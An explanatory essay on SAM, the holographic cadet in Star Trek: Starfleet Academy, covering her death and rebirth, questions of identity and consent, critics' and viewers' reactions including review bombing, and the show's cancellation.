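The case for SAM being the same person is weakest if a person needs an unbroken history, because she is lifeless before she becomes a baby. Still, *Voyager*'s crew used to switch the Doctor off between patients, and nobody thought he died each time. SAM's emitter may also have lasted through the gap. A commenter on Reactor noticed the Doctor picking up a small metal object as the childhood begins and thought it was the emitter that projects her body. If so, the same device projected the cadet, the baby and the teenager. But the emitter seems a poor basis for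 her identity, because the Doctor would hardly become someone else if he replaced his own.

Violo told Britt that the episode is "an emotional goodbye to the first version of SAM", which leads to the second. This leaves open whether she is the same person, since "version" suggests continuity but "goodbye" suggests a loss. The best argument that SAM survived is based on memory, and her friends would probably make it. But she has spent about thirty times as long with the Doctor as she did at the Academy. She may have survived much as a toddler survives in the teenager she becomes, who is the same person but has little of the toddler left.

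### Whose choice was it?

Violo told Gold Derby that it was very important to the writers to give SAM a choice about her life and death, because she had none about becoming an emissary. They do give her some choice. She picks the play, and according to Gordon she asks to go to Kasq, although in other recaps Ake makes that decision. On the way, she makes clear that she wants to live. She tells the Doctor that she has to keep talking nonsense, because while she is talking she is "not gone without ever having lived" (quoted in TrekNews).

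While SAM is lifeless, Ake, the Maker and the Doctor decide that she will start again as a baby and that the Doctor will be her father. Unlike SAM, the Doctor has the chance to refuse and think it over.

Saving SAM needs little defence, since surgeons operate on unconscious patients and her wish to live was about as clear as such a wish can be. The way she was saved needs more defence, because she had asked the Doctor to be her mentor, not to raise her. Some patients would refuse a treatment that was going to give them a different personality. SAM never got the chance to say whether she would, though Ake thought of the remedy too late to ask her.

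The remedy also benefits the Makers. Wilson explains that SAM must develop as an organic would to succeed as an envoy, so they get back a more capable emissary. It would be unfair to call this their only motive, because they had told SAM that her feelings were irrelevant to her mission and now agree to give her seventeen years to experience them.

Tarima was hurt in the same attack as SAM, but nobody rewrites her. Ake transfers her out of the War College against her will, and she storms out of Tilly's class and comes back when she is ready. Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer thought it odd that an episode so concerned with talking about feelings should cure SAM by recoding her. He also asked, in passing, whether she would have to apply to the Academy again after her reboot. That is a good question because her Makers sent the first SAM to the Academy, and a new application would have let the second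 one decide for herself.

### The second SAM at the Academy

Violo told TV Insider that SAM does not know who she is at the start of the ninth episode, "300th Night". SAM cringes at her old self, and Caleb has to assure her that she was funny and helpful. When someone remarks that she is acting out of character, she snaps that they don't know her. SlashFilm concludes that she is "a new person". Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer found her noticeably less childish but still recognisably SAM.

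She also knows things the first SAM could not. She has been six, so she knows that life at that age is all about games. She gets Caleb to think back to his childhood, and he remembers a password his mother once gave him, which leads him to years of messages from her. SAM then joins him on a stolen shuttle to find her. When he turns on his friends to leave with his mother, SAM hugs him anyway, and SlashFilm sees the hug as the original SAM coming through. Pirates arrest her, Genesis and Darem as Federation spies, but the *Athena* beams them out before anyone can execute them, and SAM runs to the Doctor once she is back aboard.

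In the finale, "Rubincon", the Doctor is the one who glitches. The pirates have surrounded the Federation with mines made of an unstable substance called Omega-47. The Doctor projects a fake explosion to make them think they have destroyed the *Athena*, but this damages his program and leaves him speaking in riddles. SAM and Jay-Den try to repair him and fail. Jay-Den then makes the crucial connection that "glue" might mean gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, and that "Rubin-con" might refer to the rubin crystals that can stabilise Omega-47. SAM writes the algorithm that controls the mines.

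Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer complained that the writers had damaged the Doctor for a pun and then forgotten that he was ill. Still, the scenes do test Ake's diagnosis in a way. The first SAM broke down after seeing a fellow cadet die. The second watches her father break down much as she once did, but she keeps working, with Genesis there to comfort her. This is a milder test, since he does not die.

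Season two had already been filmed when the first season ended. Landau told Gold Derby that it would go further into how dying and being reborn affect SAM, and Violo told Britt that it would show more of SAM's relationship with the Doctor. SlashFilm asked whether the Doctor was always a good parent, and whether the two had grown apart by the end of those seventeen years. Landau also told TV Insider that Picardo repeatedly acts with babies in the new season, which could mean flashbacks to Kasq.

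## What did critics and viewers make of SAM?

Critics paid SAM little attention in January, but most were fond of her by the end of February. Viewers' opinions of her are harder to judge because their online scores rate the whole series, and many date from its first few days.

### The series and its scores

In the week before the finale, 88% of the first season's 58 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive. The figure later settled at 85% of 62. Metacritic, which averages critics' marks, gives the series 66 out of 100 from 24 critics. The two figures suggest that most critics liked the series but few loved it. Eric Deggans of NPR, for example, found the characters promising but the show "not quite ready to prove its value" beside Kirk and Spock.

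Ordinary users were much harsher. The series' IMDb rating was 4.9 out of 10 on 16 January, the day after the premiere, and 4.6 in a later Prime Video listing. Its audience score on Rotten Tomatoes was 43% when SlashFilm checked on 18 January and had not changed by 26 January. By early March it had risen to 51%, based on more than 2,500 ratings.

Some of the low scores came from review bombing, in which many people mark a work down to punish it, often without watching it. SlashFilm's writer thought these reviewers were upset about women who aren't sex objects and about positive portrayals of LGBTQ characters. PinkNews' *New series Star Trek* (2026) adds that they called the show "woke" for including disabled characters and people of varied races and body types. Stephen Miller, the US Homeland Security Advisor, posted a scene that he called "tragic" and wanted Paramount to put William Shatner,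 the original Captain Kirk, in charge of the franchise. Two months later, when Paramount announced the end of the series, Shatner wrote that he would love to see it continue. The Geek Twins noted that the complaints had begun with the first trailer, half a year before the premiere.

Some people who disliked the series weren't review bombing it. Hollywood in Toto's critic watched the first episode and found the dialogue embarrassing, the plot twists clunky and the fights sad, but considered the "woke" trappings its least offensive part. Users don't have to give a reason for a score, so nobody can tell how many low scores were sincere. Pajiba's writer, who doesn't usually watch *Star Trek*, tried the series because of the review bombing and thought it was great.

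Even the sincere scores are weak evidence of what viewers thought of SAM, because only two episodes were out during most of the argument and she has a small part in both. Some review bombers may also have objected to her because she is a Black woman, but marking the show down for that doesn't reflect a real opinion of the character.

### January: a hologram and not much else

Jonathon Wilson of Ready Steady Cut, who gave the premiere 3.5 out of 5, described SAM as a character "whose entire personality seems to be the fact that she's a hologram". He also thought the writers had given most of the students only a single quirk or a relationship to Caleb, and that even Chancellor Ake seemed to exist to guide him. NPR's reviewer, in a piece carried by Michigan Public (2026), found so many new characters, subplots and references in the first few episodes that it wasn't clear what kind of series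 this was. SAM seems to have been thinly drawn mainly because the premiere had no room to develop her.

Pop Heist's reviewer, who admits to being rather harsh on the series, was more intrigued by SAM than by most of the cast before the season began. The reviewer loved the idea of a photonic cadet but found that SAM's optimism "can sometimes be a bit much".

### The fifth episode

"Series Acclimation Mil", in which SAM defies her Makers, changed Wilson's mind. SAM was as eager as before but now had something to lose. Wilson thought her coming-of-age story worked and gave the episode 4 out of 5.

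Den of Geek's reviewer gave the episode 4.5 out of 5 and called it the best so far. The reviewer thought the earlier episodes lacked a definite tone, which SAM's asides and on-screen drawings supplied, and hoped the other cadets would get something similar. The episode also has to explain the history of Kasq at length, but the reviewer didn't mind because the explanations helped viewers understand SAM and care about her. Although SAM's parents are streams of energy, anyone can follow a story about a young woman who disagrees with her parents over who she should be.

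Critics especially liked Kerrice Brooks, who plays SAM. Den of Geek's reviewer called her "a literal ray of sunshine" and Fangirlish's "an absolute ray of sunshine". The Geekiary's reviewer liked the "ebullient charm" she brings to SAM's naivety. Fangirlish's reviewer noticed Dr. Seuss-style lettering in some of the thought bubbles and wondered if it was a joke about *Green Eggs and Ham*, which has a character called Sam-I-Am.

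Scott Collura of IGN gave the episode 8 out of 10. He found it a sweet story about accepting what we can and can't change, and thought it could easily have been a clumsy exercise in nostalgia instead. Adrian Ruiz of But Why Tho? gave it 8.5 out of 10 for connecting SAM's story to Benjamin Sisko's legacy and to what Avery Brooks achieved by playing him. Melody McCune of Tell-Tale TV gave it 3.5 out of 5. She found the Sisko tribute moving, especially the few words Brooks speaks at the end, but thought the episode tried to fit in too much.

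Diana Keng of TV Fanatic gave it only three stars. She wrote that when SAM talks to the camera, the audience stands in for "an unknown, nearly mythological deity". Kerrice Brooks understood the scenes similarly, as a letter to Sisko.

Several of these marks probably understate how much the critics liked SAM, because they cover the whole episode, including a subplot in which Ake rehearses a diplomatic dinner. Den of Geek's reviewer thought nearly everything about the subplot was awful, including the trumpets that guests have to talk through and the main course, a fish that passes gas. Wilson called it "ill-advised", but The Geekiary's reviewer enjoyed it.

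### Too childish, or too nostalgic?

Nerd Initiative's reviewer disliked the presentation that Den of Geek liked, and nicknamed the episode "The I-PADD Kids Episode" after *Star Trek*'s tablet computers. The overlays and pop-up words reminded the reviewer of a youngster's YouTube channel. The reviewer asks whether this is because SAM is less than six months old or because the series doesn't know what it wants to be. The first explanation is better, since the graphics belong to SAM's narration and other episodes don't use them. But viewers who understand why SAM talks like this may still find an hour of it tiring.

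A more common complaint was that the episode relied too heavily on *Deep Space Nine*. Redshirts Always Die made this complaint in the title of its piece, *Starfleet Academy episode 5 features DS9 favs but little more*. Winter Is Coming's reviewer called the episode a mixed bag, was surprised by how much of it relied on the older show, and regretted that it left the most important question unaddressed, presumably what became of Sisko. Den of Geek's reviewer was glad the episode left that question open, because viewers could decide for themselves and SAM could learn something without solving the mystery.

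Defenders of the episode usually reply that newcomers can follow the story anyway. AIPT's reviewer thought it gave newcomers enough information, and Den of Geek's argued that it wasn't "a nostalgia fest for its own sake" because Sisko's history helps SAM make a decision of her own. That answers the charge that the references serve no purpose. However, critics who already know Sisko can't easily judge how the episode feels to people who don't.

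FictionMachine (2026) has the most careful version of the objection. Its reviewer found the episode mostly excellent but also "a different episode for different viewers", depending on how much *Star Trek* they had seen and which kind they liked. The reviewer also wondered how early a new drama should attempt an episode so heavy with continuity. This was the first episode about SAM, so viewers who didn't know or care about Sisko had to get to know her through him. The writers could have avoided this by giving her a smaller story first.

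### The eighth episode

Den of Geek gave full marks to "The Life of the Stars", in which SAM dies and the Doctor raises her again from infancy. Its reviewer admired how closely the episode follows *Our Town*, and was most moved by the last eight minutes, which cut between SAM's childhood and the cadets' performance of the play. The reviewer was also pleased that the writers dealt with the aftermath of the *Miyazaki* attack, which they had handled more clumsily the week before.

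Keith R.A. DeCandido of Reactor praised it for the same reason. In older *Star Trek* series, a trauma rarely outlasted the episode it happened in. His main example is Geordi La Forge, the engineer in *The Next Generation*, who is brainwashed by enemies in one episode and never mentions it again in three more seasons and four films. *Voyager* dropped the Doctor's grief for Belle in the same way, and "The Life of the Stars" finally returned to it. DeCandido also liked what the episode did with *Our Town*, though he has always despised the play.

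Several critics preferred SAM's half of the episode to the theatre class. Wilson gave the episode 3.5 out of 5 because he found the cadets' discussions of the play self-congratulatory, but he called the scenes with SAM and the Doctor "genuinely thought-provoking and oddly moving". Pop Heist's reviewer also thought their story stood out. The Geekiary's reviewer found the episode sometimes profound and sometimes a little annoying.

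Much of this praise was for the Doctor. Winter Is Coming's reviewer thought the episode came close to failing for a long stretch before it succeeded, and that Robert Picardo's performance deserved an award. DeCandido also singled out Picardo. This focus is understandable, since SAM is lifeless for part of the episode and a baby for another part, while the Doctor has to make the difficult decision. Reviews of the fifth episode are therefore better evidence of what critics thought of SAM herself.

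There were fewer complaints than one might expect that SAM's death was too easy to undo, given that she dies and returns within an hour of television and her classmates wait only two weeks. Brian MacNamara of TL;DR Movie Reviews said he could get nitpicky about "time-dilation-shenanigans", but that this didn't spoil a wonderful episode. The best defence is that her return takes seventeen years of the Doctor's life, and she comes back slightly changed. But these consequences will seem real only if season two shows what those years did to them both.

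### What viewers said

The comments under DeCandido's review are a better guide to viewers' opinions than the scores, because the commenters had clearly watched the episode. But they are dedicated fans, and a few of them wrote a large share of the comments. Most liked the episode, and even a commenter who didn't thought the scenes on Kasq had its best acting. One was pleased that the Makers turned out to be understanding rather than remaining stock overbearing parents. Another wondered whether SAM, having been brought up by the Doctor, would now love opera as he does.

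The sharpest criticism of how the writers handled SAM was about her taste in plays. One commenter argued that because she isn't human and her aesthetic sense is brand new, she had no reason to favour plays from 20th-century America over those from, say, 28th-century Andoria, another Federation world. But the commenter accepted that the story needed a play its audience might know.

Viewers who left only a numerical rating seem to have been less favorable. Redshirts Always Die's *Starfleet Academy's 'The Life of the Stars' is way better* defends the episode against a low user rating and gives the relationship between the Doctor and SAM as the top reason to watch. Some of those users may have disliked SAM, and others were probably marking down the series, as they had since January.

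### Cancellation and the final season

On 23 March 2026, eleven days after the finale, CBS Studios and Paramount+ announced that the second season would be the last. Their statement praised the series and gave no reason for ending it. TheWrap noted that the first season had never appeared in Nielsen's weekly list of the ten most-watched streaming series. Comics Beat reported that low ratings were the cause, but left open whether the online backlash had affected them. In a farewell letter, Alex Kurtzman and Noga Landau wrote of *Star Trek*'s respect for all life, "whether carbon or silicon-based", but did not mention SAM directly.

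Two weeks later, the Critics Choice Association (2026) announced that Brooks would share an Ensemble Award with Tig Notaro, Karim Diané and Gina Yashere at its celebration of LGBTQ+ film and television on 29 May. The citation praises the show's queer love stories, in particular Jay-Den as the first gay Klingon and the romance between Notaro's and Yashere's characters. It doesn't mention SAM, so the award honours Brooks more as part of the cast than for her character.

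In October, *Divisive Star Trek spin-off confirms role for British film legend* (Griffin, 2026) reported an announcement at New York Comic Con that the ten episodes of season two will arrive in March 2027. The producers had no chance to rewrite SAM for that season in response to her reviews, because they started filming it in August 2025, five months before the series premiered, and finished on 24 February 2026, two days before viewers saw her die.
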